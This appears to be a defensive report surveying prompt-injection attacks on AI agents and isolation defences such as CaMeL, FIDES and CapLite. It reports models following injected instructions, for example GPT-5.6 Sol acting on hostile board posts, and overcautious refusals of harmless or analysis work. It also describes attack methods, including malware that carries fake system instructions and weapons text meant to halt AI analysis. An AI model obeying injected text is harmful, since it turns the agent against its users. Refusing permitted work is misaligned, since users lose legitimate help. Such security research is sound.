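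Attacks succeeded less often in other settings. In 14 scenarios where the model operated a screen, Shade succeeded in 2 of 2,800 attempts on Fable 5.1. In 110 web-browsing scenarios, 2.64% of attempts succeeded without safeguards, and none succeeded when Anthropic switched on both the probes and another classifier that blocks dangerous actions. However, the browsing attacks were a weaker test because testers had written them against Claude Opus 4.7 and did not adapt them to the newer models.

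### Contests with human attackers

People still find attacks that automated methods miss. *How vulnerable are AI agents to indirect prompt injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) reports a public contest in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's reply to the user. Participants succeeded 8,648 times and beat every model at least once. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

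Attacks on the same model, Opus 4.5, succeeded 4.7% of the time in the earlier Gray Swan test and 0.5% of the time in this contest. The two tests used different tasks, and the contest counted many poor attempts by beginners, while a benchmark keeps only attacks that have already worked at least once. Some of the contest's attack methods worked on several companies' models and in about half the scenarios, which suggests that running two different models side by side may add less safety than hoped.

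In one encouraging case, a personal assistant withstood about 6,000 attacks after its owner invited the public to try. If the attempts had been independent and equally good, we could be 95% confident that the success rate was below about 1 in 2,000. But the rate could still be just below that, in which case another 6,000 attempts would very probably include a success. The attackers were also volunteers with little to gain, and a state trying to get into a data centre would put more work into each attempt.

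### Training a model to rank its instructions

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) describes a method for training models to rank instructions by source. The developer's system message, which sets the model's general task, comes first. The user's messages come next, and material from tools, such as web pages and e-mails, comes last.

The model should follow lower-ranking instructions that are compatible with the higher-ranking ones. For these examples, the researchers split a request into parts, place the parts at different levels, and train the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For examples of conflict, they add a conflicting instruction to a low-ranking text and train the model to give the answer it would have given without that instruction.

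"The Instruction Hierarchy" compares a version of GPT-3.5 trained to prioritize system messages over conflicting user instructions with the same model after ordinary training. Robustness improved by up to 63% against attempts to extract the system message and by over 30% against jailbreaks, although the training examples included no jailbreaks. The model sometimes refused harmless requests that looked like attacks. Because both versions used the same underlying model, the gains must have come from the training.

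This training teaches the model a strong habit of ranking its sources, but experiments by Ye and colleagues suggest that an attacker may get around the ranking by imitating the style of a trusted source.

OpenAI now combines the ranking with an automated attacker, GPT-Red, which looks for injections that work. OpenAI trains the model to resist these injections while still completing legitimate tasks. On GPT-Red's own tests of indirect injection, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 96.23%. On tests of whether a user could override the developer's instructions, Astra scored 99.99%. But on Gray Swan's set, written by people outside OpenAI, attackers succeeded against Astra 8.5% of the time within 15 attempts.

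Different ways of counting account for part of this gap. If each attempt had a 0.21% chance of success and attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts would be about 3%. The rest of the gap may reflect training and testing with the same attacker, since a model can learn to resist one attacker and remain weak against others, as KataGo did in its nine-round contest. OpenAI partly guarded against this in its jailbreak tests by taking half of the fixed prompts from an attacker that was not used in training, and Astra resisted that attacker well too.

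OpenAI also tested injection through a message board, apparently for AI agents, that an agent found during a browsing task. Posts on the board encouraged the agent to reveal private information or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed such instructions in 52% of runs. Astra read or replied to the board in 27% of runs but did not follow the instructions in any. The developers had repeatedly revised the test to provoke bad behaviour, so 52% is not the rate to expect in everyday use. The improvement is still notable because earlier injection tests had mostly used planted text that claimed to come from a human.

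Google DeepMind has trained its models in a similar way. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes running adaptive attacks continuously against successive versions of Gemini and using the successful ones to make later versions more resistant. One lesson is that a more capable model is not necessarily more secure.

### More time to reason

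Many recent models can write out a chain of reasoning before they act. In principle, this gives a model a chance to detect that a sentence in a web page is an instruction that did not come from its user.

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. They gave two OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, tasks such as arithmetic problems and questions about web pages, with planted text meant to force a particular wrong answer. They varied the attacker's resources and the computing power the model spent on reasoning. In many of the tests, the attack success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer, even though it had not been trained against those particular attacks.

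Extra reasoning helped little, however, where the rule was vague, for example when the model had to decide whether a request counted as misuse. An attacker could then look for a reading of the rule that permitted the request, and longer reasoning did not make the rule clearer. The researchers also found attacks on the reasoning itself, some of which made the model think less than usual. Others drew it into long, unproductive chains of thought that used more computing power without making it safer.

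Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) reached a more pessimistic result in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* They confirmed that longer reasoning often protects the final answer of open reasoning models. But longer reasoning made the models less secure if an attacker could see the reasoning or if the model could use tools while reasoning, because each extra step was another opportunity for something harmful to appear. A defender could hide its reasoning from outsiders, but it would probably need to use tools while reasoning.

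Anthropic's two cards give a further comparison, because Gray Swan attacked some models both with and without extended reasoning. (The July card mislabelled its figures without reasoning for the newest models, so those below come from the corrected September card.)

| Model and test | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, programming, earlier attacker | 7.0% | 17.4% |
| Opus 4.8, operating a screen | 7.1% | 6.2% |
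| Opus 5, operating a screen | 0.2% | 3.6% |
| Opus 5, programming, new attacker | 90.9% | 84.9% |
| Sonnet 5, programming, new attacker | 19.5% | 40.3% |

Reasoning more than halved the rate of successful attacks in three of the five cases, but the models did slightly worse with it in the other two. Reasoning may help a model notice attacks it would recognise if it paid attention, but not attacks that still look legitimate after careful thought. The new attacker had trained long enough to find many attacks of the second kind against Opus 5. The cards include no test of this explanation, and the attackers may instead have been better adapted to one setting than the other.

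### Size and general ability

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues from FAR.AI (2024) tested open models with up to about 12 billion weights, from families whose members differ mainly in size. They attacked each model before and after training it on adversarial examples. Larger models were not reliably more robust before this training, but they learned to resist attacks from fewer examples and coped better with attacks that differed from the ones they had seen.

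The commercial figures mostly fit this pattern, although they are harder to interpret. Within the GPT-5.6 family, the most capable model, Sol, was also the most robust. Attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against Sol, compared with 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna. OpenAI presumably trained all three against injection in similar ways, so the difference may come from capability. But Sol was hardly more robust than GPT-5.5 (20.8%), which is a generation older. The large improvement came with Astra, which was more capable than Sol but had also received more training against GPT-Red.

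Results for Anthropic's models suggest more clearly that capability alone does not prevent hijacking. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan injection test. But in the July system card's web-browsing test, run with safeguards off, attacks succeeded in 29.7% of attempts against Mythos 5, compared with 3.7% against Opus 5 and 0.9% against Sonnet 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 describes it as less capable than the Opus and Mythos models. Sonnet 5 was also the hardest of the four models to hijack under the new programming attacker.

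Sonnet 5 does not have a general advantage, since it did worse than both Opus 5 and Mythos 5 on Gray Swan's fixed set. It may have been trained more effectively for browsing and programming, or the attacks may have worked better on related models, because testers had developed many of them against older Opus models. The order of the models changes from one test to the next, which suggests that capability alone does not determine the results. Dziemian and colleagues also found only a weak relationship between capability and robustness across the 13 models in their contest. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the more capable models, had the highest attack success rate.

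Greater capability could plausibly make a model either easier or harder to hijack. A weak model may resist a complicated planted instruction by accident, because it doesn't notice the instruction or can't carry it out. A stronger model can do what the instruction asks. It can also better judge who probably wrote the instruction and what its user would want, but it needs targeted training to apply that understanding reliably at the right moment.

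No developer has published an experiment that measures how much capability and defences against injection each contribute to a leading model's resistance. Such an experiment would train copies of the model at several levels of capability, each with and without the same defence, and attack all of them with equally strong adaptive attackers. The nearest evidence still comes from the small models of Howe and colleagues, who also compared how much computing power each side needed. At every size they studied, an attacker could overcome additional training with less computing power than the training had used. The attacker's advantage shrank as the models grew, and if that trend continued far enough, attacks on a sufficiently large model could take more computing power than they were worth. It is unknown whether the trend does continue, since even their largest model was tiny beside today's leading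 ones.

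## Can untrusted input be kept away from the part that chooses actions?

Even the most resistant language models fail far too often for a defender that reads a million hostile messages a day. An isolation design limits the harm that successful attacks on a model can do by never letting the component that chooses actions read untrusted input. Ordinary code enforces this separation, so the protection doesn't depend on how well a model resists a hostile message, and the code could be formally verified.

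### Two models, one in quarantine

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed dividing an assistant between two language models. The privileged model takes requests from the user and can use tools, such as those for sending an e-mail or deleting a file. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools, and the designer assumes an attacker could take it over at any moment. An ordinary software program, the controller, runs the tools and carries data between the models.

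Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest e-mail:

1. The privileged model tells the controller to fetch the e-mail. The controller stores the text under the name VAR1 and tells the privileged model only the name.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1. The controller gives the real text to the quarantined model and stores its answer as VAR2.
3. The privileged model tells the controller to show VAR2 to the user.

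If the e-mail contains an instruction to delete every file, the quarantined model may try to follow it, but it can only produce text. The privileged model could delete the files, but it never sees the instruction. Willison allows one exception to this separation, which is that the controller can pass the quarantined model's answer to the privileged model after checking that it is one of a fixed set of categories.

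He called his own proposal "pretty bad" because it makes assistants complicated to build and less pleasant to use. A single programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model removes the protection. An attacker can also manipulate the user, for instance with a summary that persuades them to paste private data into a hostile website.

*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes another weakness, which researchers at Google DeepMind found later. A user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. The privileged model plans the right steps, but it has to rely on the quarantined model to find the address. An attacker who can edit the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address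 instead. The controller then follows the unchanged plan and sends the document to the attacker.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), which gives machine-checked definitions of such defences, describes a similar leak. The injection cannot add an action to the plan, but it makes the quarantined model copy private notes into a reply, which the system then sends as planned.

### One request through CaMeL

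Google DeepMind's answer was CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. It keeps the two models and also records where every piece of data came from. CaMeL handles the request "send the document to the address in the meeting notes" as follows.

The privileged model, which sees only the request, writes a program in a restricted version of the language Python. It might look like this:

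```
notes    = find_meeting_notes()
name     = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
address  = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's address?", notes)
document = fetch_document(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program line by line and calls the tools itself. It attaches a label to every value. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that the label records the value's sources and who may read it. In this program, the label on "notes" shows that the text came from a file other people can edit. The quarantined model worked out "name" and "address" from the notes, so their labels show the same source.

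Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that takes the tool, its arguments and their labels and returns "allow" or "deny". The policy for finding notes might always return "allow". The policy for sending e-mail might require that the user already trusts the recipient's address and that the recipient is allowed to read the attachment. If the policy denies the call, the system can ask the user to approve it.

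An attacker who can edit the notes might try three things:

- **Adding an instruction to delete every file.** This fails, because no line of the program deletes anything and the quarantined model cannot add one.
- **Replacing Bob's address with the attacker's.** The quarantined model returns the false address and the program reaches its last line. The policy then finds that the address came from the notes and is not one the user trusts, so the interpreter does not send the e-mail. This is the attack that succeeds against the two-model pattern.
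- **Changing the name of the document Bob wanted.** Suppose the attacker replaces the name of a signed contract with that of an outdated draft. The quarantined model returns the wrong name and the interpreter fetches the draft. If Bob's real address is on the user's list and he may read both documents, the policy allows the e-mail. This attack succeeds.

The design of CaMeL's interpreter guarantees that untrusted data cannot add an action to the program or redirect an action to a target the policy forbids. This holds even if the attacker chooses every word the quarantined model writes, as long as the labels are right and the interpreter has no bugs. But the attacker can still choose among the targets the policy permits. If the policy trusts everyone at the user's company, for example, the attacker could redirect the document to an accomplice who works there.

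The guarantee also doesn't cover whether the quarantined model's answers are true, so CaMeL contains hijacking without preventing misjudgement. In the third attack, the system still carries out its user's request, but it uses false information about what Bob wanted.

Labels make the system restrictive because they depend on where a value came from, not what it contains. In the labelled version of the reply example from *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, the notes are marked private, so anything the quarantined model writes after reading them is marked private too. A policy can then stop the leak, but it would also stop a harmless reply that the model wrote after reading the notes.

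### Plans that depend on what is read

An assistant can't fully plan some requests in advance. To "do the tasks due today on my list", for example, it first has to find out what those tasks are. A CaMeL program can loop over hidden values or branch on them, but the planner has to write every branch without access to the values, so it can't make a new plan in response to them.

Many other defences have a similar limit. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 41 defences of all kinds and concludes that 34 could not support tasks in which the next action depends on what the agent has just read. A common example is a programming task in which the agent has to follow a project's setup instructions.

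*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that gives the planner more freedom. In information-flow control, data carries labels that record where it came from and limit what it may influence, and code enforces those limits. FIDES uses one label to show whether the data is trusted and another to list who may read it. When the system combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece is, and only people on both lists may read it. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read a report, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read an e-mail, then only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

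The planner's conversation history also has a label, which starts as "trusted". When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES hides the text in a variable so that the history stays trusted. Trusted details, such as an amount of money, remain visible. The planner may open a variable, but doing so makes its history untrusted, and the policy will then block most consequential actions.

There is also a middle way, in which the quarantined model answers a question about the hidden text in a fixed form. Suppose the user wants the assistant to look through three e-mails for a meeting request and, if it finds one, to add the meeting to the calendar:

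1. The planner has the quarantined model answer only "yes" or "no" to whether there is a request.
2. The planner reads the answer. If it is "no", the planner stops.
3. If it is "yes", the quarantined model extracts the details of the meeting into a new variable.
4. The planner passes this variable, unopened, to the calendar tool.

If the answer can only be "yes" or "no", a hostile e-mail can make it wrong but can't insert an instruction into it. The answer is still untrusted data, so the policy needs an explicit exception for it.

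Even such small answers can give an attacker a good deal of influence. Twenty yes-or-no answers have about a million possible combinations (2²⁰), and an attacker who controls all of them can make the system follow any course of action the planner prepared. Suppose the defender in the data centre disconnects a server whenever its quarantined model reports an infection there. An attacker who can produce false reports for every server can shut down the whole centre without giving the defender any instructions. A limit on disconnections per hour would prevent this, but it would also slow the response to a real outbreak.

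Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES can stop an agent from copying secret data into something outsiders can see. But someone who watches which tools the agent calls, or when, may still be able to infer part of the secret. To prevent that, the policy would have to forbid nearly every visible action after the agent has read anything secret, which the researchers considered too restrictive.

### What an injection can still change

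In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) collect six designs meant to ensure that untrusted input cannot trigger a harmful action after a model has read it. They think general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to give reliable guarantees, so each design deliberately limits what the agent can do.

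| Pattern | How it works | What an injection can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if it is in the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads any outside data | The content of those actions, such as the text of an e-mail |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as "yes" or "no" | The answer about the attacker's own document |
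| Two models | The planner handles untrusted text only by name | The text behind the name |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a program, as in CaMeL | The values that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's message after the model has acted on it, before the model writes a reply | The action, but not the reply |

In one of their examples, an assistant has to send today's schedule to the user's boss, John Doe. The request gives his address, so an injection in the calendar cannot change the recipient. But it can rewrite the schedule to say anything, and John Doe will probably believe it. Costa and colleagues give a similar case in which the user asks for a summary of three e-mails, and an instruction hidden in one of them makes the quarantined model return an empty summary. A stricter policy could also require the text of every outgoing message to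 be trusted, but then the assistant could never send anyone a summary of e-mails from strangers.

Tests of isolation designs tend to leave such attacks out. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES in AgentDojo, which simulates an office, a bank, a travel service and the messaging program Slack. They counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES with its policy checks on. AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three successes against FIDES, but the researchers discounted them because they excluded cases in which the checks had blocked the action, the policy permitted it, or the attack only altered a text. This is a reasonable way to measure hijacking, but it doesn't measure how often an attacker could mislead the system.

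Wang and colleagues tested misleading attacks. In one type, the user tells the agent to choose between two actions based on a condition, and the attacker plants a false fact, such as an invented weather report, to trigger the wrong one. Two defences that check an agent's actions stopped nearly all attempts to make it use a different tool. They did little against false facts, altered details or corrupted calculations, because the resulting actions looked legitimate. The tests used one small model. They did not include CaMeL or FIDES, but neither system checks whether a weather report is true.

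The survey also found that none of the 41 defences protects an agent's ability to keep working. An attacker who cannot take over a defender might still keep it busy, or fill its data with so much untrusted material that its own policy blocks actions it needs to take.

### Who writes the policy?

*Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026) points out that the guarantees of CaMeL and FIDES take the policy as given. CaMeL's designers list the work of writing and maintaining policies as one of its limitations. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, finds such policies hard to think through and is nervous about any system that expects ordinary users to do so.

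Someone also has to decide which data to trust. In the FIDES experiments, the researchers labelled a data field as untrusted if at least one attack in AgentDojo used it. This gave them a clear baseline, but people protecting a real system can't know in advance which fields attackers will use. In the data centre, for instance, a log entry may come from a trusted machine and still contain a username that a stranger typed into a login page.

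Such a mistake would be easy to miss. In one AgentDojo task, the agent is told to change the user's password if it finds a suspicious bank transaction. FIDES hid the transaction descriptions from the planner but showed it the amounts, which were labeled "trusted". The planner treated a large payment as suspicious and changed the password without reading the description. This broke no rule, and nobody had attacked the system. But an outsider who can pay into such an account chooses the amount, and could trigger the same action.

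A system can ask a person whenever the policy doesn't settle a question, but people who have to approve many actions soon approve them without looking. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, designed Prudentia to ask fewer questions. It adds to FIDES a planner that is given the policy and tries to avoid breaking it. It can also ask the user to approve a piece of data instead of each action that follows from it. If an e-mail lists ten jobs, the user can approve the e-mail once and the agent does all ten without asking again. With OpenAI's o4-mini model, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as FIDES and completed slightly fewer tasks. But a person who approves a whole e-mail has to notice anything hostile in it, and an AI defender may have to act faster than anyone can read.

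Copty and colleagues instead derive a profile of an agent's purpose from its organisation's rules, its role and its configuration. The profile helps to distinguish requests that look alike. For example, a security agent may have good reason to analyse the text of a prompt injection, while a travel-booking agent does not. Using the profile to sort requests into legitimate, out of scope, abusive and malicious raised the average score from 45% to 79%, on a measure that counts both missed cases and false alarms. The profile is therefore useful as an additional check, but a classifier with that score cannot provide a guarantee. The researchers also acknowledge that a profile may be incomplete or misrepresent the rules it came from.

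Several defences have the agent's own model write the rules. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested these defences with 15 openly available models, 13 of which have between 1.7 and 12 billion weights. Each model faced 929 pairings of AgentDojo's tasks and attacks, for a total of 13,935. In a defence called Progent, the model writes a policy that lists what the agent may do. Attacks got past these policies 676 times, across 14 of the 15 models. Two other defences, in which the model writes a plan or a set of constraints for code to enforce, let through 435 and 214 attacks.

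Only 20 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, whose designers wrote its policies. However, the models often failed to write a working program. Eight of them failed in more than 15% of attempts, and one failed in 68%. A broken program usually only leaves the task undone, whereas a bad policy lets an attacker in.

The more capable of the 15 models were not reliably better at writing either. In the Qwen3 family, the success rate of attacks against Progent rose from 3% on the smallest model to 14% on the largest, because larger models followed injected instructions more often and their policies did not make up for it. All these models are small by current standards and ran without extended reasoning, so the result is weak evidence about a superintelligence, but it is a good reason not to let a small model write its own permissions.

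CapLite, the researchers' own system, doesn't let the model decide what it may do. Fixed rules classify each tool by the verbs in its description, so "get" and "search" mark a tool that only reads, while "send" and "pay" mark one that changes something. CapLite blocks any tool it can't classify. The planner must commit to every change before the system reads any outside data. Code then permits a change only if each recipient, amount, object and destination appears exactly in the user's request, or if the user confirms the change.

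The request about the meeting notes shows the drawback of this. Because Bob's address is in the notes and not in the request, CapLite always has to ask the user before sending the document, whereas CaMeL could skip that step if the user already trusted the address.

None of the 13,935 attacks succeeded against CapLite. Xu and colleagues then removed parts of it and ran 7,432 attacks on eight of the models. Without the final check, 106 attacks succeeded, and when the planner could add changes after reading, 53 did, so both restrictions are necessary. But injected text can still alter dates, the wording of messages and the agent's final answer to its user. One attack goal in AgentDojo is only to make the agent include a certain sentence in its answer. CapLite does not defend against this, and they left it out of their count.

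A superintelligent defender could write a careful policy before reading anything untrusted, and prove that its code enforces the policy. It would still have to express what it wants in terms that code can check. If data carries labels recording where it came from, code can easily enforce a rule like "No message from outside may change who has access." "Disconnect a machine only if it is really infected" is hard to enforce this way, because the labels don't show whether a report of infection is true.

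### The cost in usefulness

The table compares the three systems on AgentDojo when nobody attacks them. The CaMeL and CapLite figures are averages over the 15 models that Xu and colleagues tested. The FIDES figures are averages over the four simulated settings with a larger model, GPT-4o, so they are not directly comparable. Without a defence, the models in the first and last rows used about 28,000 tokens per task.

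| System | What the code guarantees | Tasks completed without and with the defence | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | No action from outside the program, and none that the policy forbids | 59% and 25% | 94,000 tokens per task |
| FIDES | No action that the policy forbids, given the labels | 84% and 50% | Extra calls to the quarantined model |
| CapLite | No change added after reading, and no recipient, amount or destination that the user did not state or confirm | 59% and 28% | 17,000 tokens per task |

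CaMeL takes a lot of computation to run, partly because the model may try to repair a broken program up to ten times. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL much slower than simple filters, because its programs are longer than ordinary requests to use a tool.

Some of the lost usefulness comes from planners' mistakes, and this part shrinks as models improve. In the travel setting, FIDES completed 41% of tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with the reasoning model o1. Gemma-4-12B, which failed to produce a working CaMeL program only 3% of the time, completed 56% of tasks under attack with CaMeL and 63% without it. But on the largest model in the study, the gap was still 30 percentage points. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that CaMeL will reduce usefulness less as models get better at planning and programming.

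A better planner cannot recover the rest, because the policy deliberately forbids some tasks. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks involve reading a file and doing what it says, which FIDES is designed to prevent. Costa and colleagues found that the right actions depended on the content of the data in 5% of office tasks, 10% of travel tasks, 43% of messaging tasks and 44% of banking tasks.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that these comparisons are unfair to isolation designs, because a careful owner would make an undefended agent ask before every action with consequences. With the model o3-mini, an ordinary agent under this rule completed 24% of AgentDojo's tasks without human help, while FIDES completed 50% and Prudentia 59%, so isolation makes an agent more useful by this measure.

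Isolation can also keep untrusted text from confusing a planner. On simulated versions of the websites GitLab and Reddit, attackers diverted an ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of attempts, depending on the model and the site. They never diverted Prudentia, which isolates its planner and completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent in every comparison. On Reddit with o3-mini, Prudentia completed 58% of tasks, compared with 25% for the ordinary agent. But the tasks only involved posting a comment or voting for a post, so the planner never needed the text that strangers had written.

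A superintelligent planner would presumably make very few mistakes, so nearly all of the remaining loss would come from tasks that the policy forbids. The policy could forbid a larger share of tasks for an AI defender than for the banking assistant, since much of a defender's work is reacting to what strangers send.

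## What must a defender still read?

The defender in the data centre can discard much untrusted input without interpreting it. Its machines can exchange short messages in a fixed format, protected by keys that only they hold. Simple hardware can drop everything else, so an attacker without the keys cannot get a message through. The machines' software can be kept in read-only memory, where no message can alter it.

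An AI defender can't avoid reading content that it has to judge. It can't tell whether an attached file is malicious without examining the file, or find an intruder's traffic among the customers' traffic without looking at both. It also has to read requests from strangers, reports of newly discovered software flaws, and the updates meant to fix them. Cameras and other physical sensors raise the same problem. CaMeL and similar designs keep such material away from the part that chooses actions, but some component still has to read it and pass on a conclusion.

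### A detector that can only raise an alarm

*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, a post on an AI safety forum, imagines an "AI immune system" for the internet, which includes a network of devices that use electromagnetic pulses to shut down any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI agents. In a later exchange about this idea, one participant suspected that anything able to recognise a rogue AI would have to be a big, complex system, and that big, complex systems can be hacked. Another answered that complexity matters less than what the attacker can control, and sketched a design:

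1. A cluster of exposed machines shares the work of reading traffic, and drops whatever exceeds its capacity.
2. A machine that finds something suspicious fills in a few fixed fields, such as the sender's address and the reason for suspicion.
3. A small separate device turns these fields into an encrypted alert and sends it. The device is simple enough for its builders to check thoroughly.
4. A central supervisor receives the alerts over a local network. It has no connection to the outside world, and its builders have tested that it can safely receive any combination of field values.
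5. Each reading machine also signals a hundred times a second that it is still running, so an attacker can't crash it unnoticed.
6. A person looks at the alert and a log of the traffic that caused it before the system acts.

Someone who takes over a reading machine can change the contents of its alerts but can't send the supervisor anything except an alert. The attacker's only useful options are therefore to raise a false alarm or to keep the machine running without reporting the attack. An attack can also go unreported without a break-in if the detector fails to recognise it.

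The first participant then turned to the detector's accuracy, and set out a four-way dilemma:

- **Imprecise and quick to act.** The system shuts down huge numbers of innocent computers.
- **Imprecise and reluctant to act.** A rogue AI can probably go unnoticed.
- **Precise and never updated.** The builders must have solved a very hard problem once and for all, without testing their detector on any later AI.
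- **Precise because of constant updates.** An attacker can now target the people who write the updates and everything else involved in producing them.

Even a low false alarm rate can create a lot of work. If a detector scans ten million harmless messages a day and wrongly flags one in 10,000, people must check 1,000 false alarms daily. At five minutes each, that would keep ten people busy full time.

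The dilemma is most serious when every response is as drastic as destroying a computer. A defender that only disconnects a suspicious machine for ten minutes can tolerate many more mistakes. The defender could also use digital signatures and verified code to prevent tampering with updates on their way to the detector. But each new version of a learned detector has to be trained on recent attacks, which contain data written by attackers.

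### What twenty bits can do

How much power a hijacked reader has over the supervisor depends partly on the size of an alert. Suppose an alert has 20 bits. Twelve of them identify one of 4,096 machines, four give one of 16 reasons, and four give one of 16 levels of urgency:

2¹² × 2⁴ × 2⁴ = 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible alerts

If the defender has proved that the channel carries nothing else, an attacker with complete control of the reader can only choose among about a million messages. The defender can check the supervisor's reaction to every one of them in less than 18 minutes, at 1,000 messages a second. A 2,000-character e-mail, at eight bits per character, has about 10⁴⁸¹⁶ possible versions, which is far too many to check.

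The check covers one alert at a time. If the supervisor's response also depends on earlier alerts, there are about a trillion possible sequences of two alerts and about 10⁶⁰ of ten. The defender then needs a supervisor that keeps no information about an alert after handling it, or a proof that covers every sequence. At one alert a second, the alerts also carry 1.7 million bits a day, enough for more than 200,000 characters of text. This is harmless while only verified code handles the fields, but if a language model searched the alert history for patterns, an attacker could in principle send it a message across many alerts. A limit of ten alerts an hour would reduce the flow to 25 characters an hour.

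Even a verified supervisor would act on a false alert, as with the false infection reports that could shut down the data centre. Making the alert smaller doesn't help, because a single bit is enough for a false alarm and a smaller alert gives the supervisor less information to check the claim against. The forum design deals with this by showing a person the original traffic, but then the person is reading what the attacker wrote. If the defender has to respond faster than people can, another neural network must read the traffic instead, which again exposes a learned component to hostile content.

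The designer can still limit the harm by choosing responses that do little damage if the alert is false, such as moving a machine's work to spare hardware. Wiping the machine over a false alert may cause the damage the attacker wanted.

### Malware written for AI analysts

Attackers have started putting material in their programs for AI defenders to read. They have plenty of room, because a scanner may process a whole file while the computer runs only the instructions in it. Comments, unused text and padding can change a network's output without changing what the program does. A scanner that outputs only a score has this problem too. α,β-CROWN found rule-breaking inputs for some malware classifiers, which hints at the problem, although such an input is not necessarily a working program.

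If the analyst is a language model, the attacker can also give it written instructions. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a program called Skynet, which someone uploaded to the malware-sharing site VirusTotal in June 2025. It contained a message telling any AI that read it to forget its earlier instructions, act as a calculator, and reply that it had detected no malware. The researchers gave the code to OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, and both ignored the message and continued their analysis. Skynet looked like an unfinished experiment because it printed the data it collected on the screen instead of sending it to anyone.

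By 2026, some attackers were trying to stop the analysis altogether. Schneier (2026), in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, reports that at least one developer had added text about nuclear and biological weapons to spyware. The file starts with a long comment that contains this text and fake system instructions, and the computer skips the comment when it runs the file. A language model given the comment may refuse to continue the analysis because it was trained to avoid those subjects.

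SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* describes another program with the same aim, which the researchers link with high confidence to a group aligned with North Korea. The program carries 38 fake system failure messages, meant to make an AI analyst treat its own session as unreliable and stop. Paganini's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) adds that scanners that inspect files without running them did not yet detect it.

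These cases show that attackers expect AI analysts to read their code, but not that the tricks work. According to an analysis quoted by Schneier, the weapons text doesn't affect older methods, such as looking for known patterns in the code or watching what a program does. The trick mainly threatens systems that ask a language model first. Still, relying on the older methods alone is risky, since scanners had missed Gaslight.

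A defender could treat a refusal as a sign of danger and quarantine any file that its analyst won't finish reading. Ordinary code can enforce that rule, and the spyware's author would gain nothing from the comment. But anyone could then get a harmless document blocked by adding a paragraph about weapons to it.

A small, fast model may be unable to remove all hostile text before the main model reads it. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that for some specially constructed language models, no filter much faster than the model itself can distinguish hostile prompts from harmless ones.

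Defenders can use prompt injection as well. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (2024) presents Mantis, which plants injections in a system's replies to an attacking AI agent. The injected instructions are suited to what the agent is doing at that moment and disrupt the attack. Mantis's success depends on whether attackers can modify their models to resist it. Attackers could also put people back in charge, which would make the attack more expensive and harder to scale. But an attacker whose agent is disrupted can start another one, while a defender whose AI analyst is hijacked may lose control of its machines.

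### Memory and training data

A hostile message can also affect a defender long after the defender reads it. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that place text in an assistant's long-term memory or in documents it will look up later, so the text returns in future sessions. It also describes a way around designs in which the model fixes its plan before it reads anything untrusted. The injected text makes the model write a conditional instruction into the conversation, such as to take a certain action when the user next says thanks, and the model acts on it only in a later step. Labels that record where data came from can prevent these attacks only if they stay attached when the system stores the data and reads it back.

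Training can make an attack's effect permanent. When developers retrain a defender after each failure, as KataGo's did after the ring attack, the defender learns partly from examples that its enemies produced. In data poisoning, an attacker plants examples for the defender to learn from. Poisoning requires less access than the undetectable backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues, which need a dishonest trainer.

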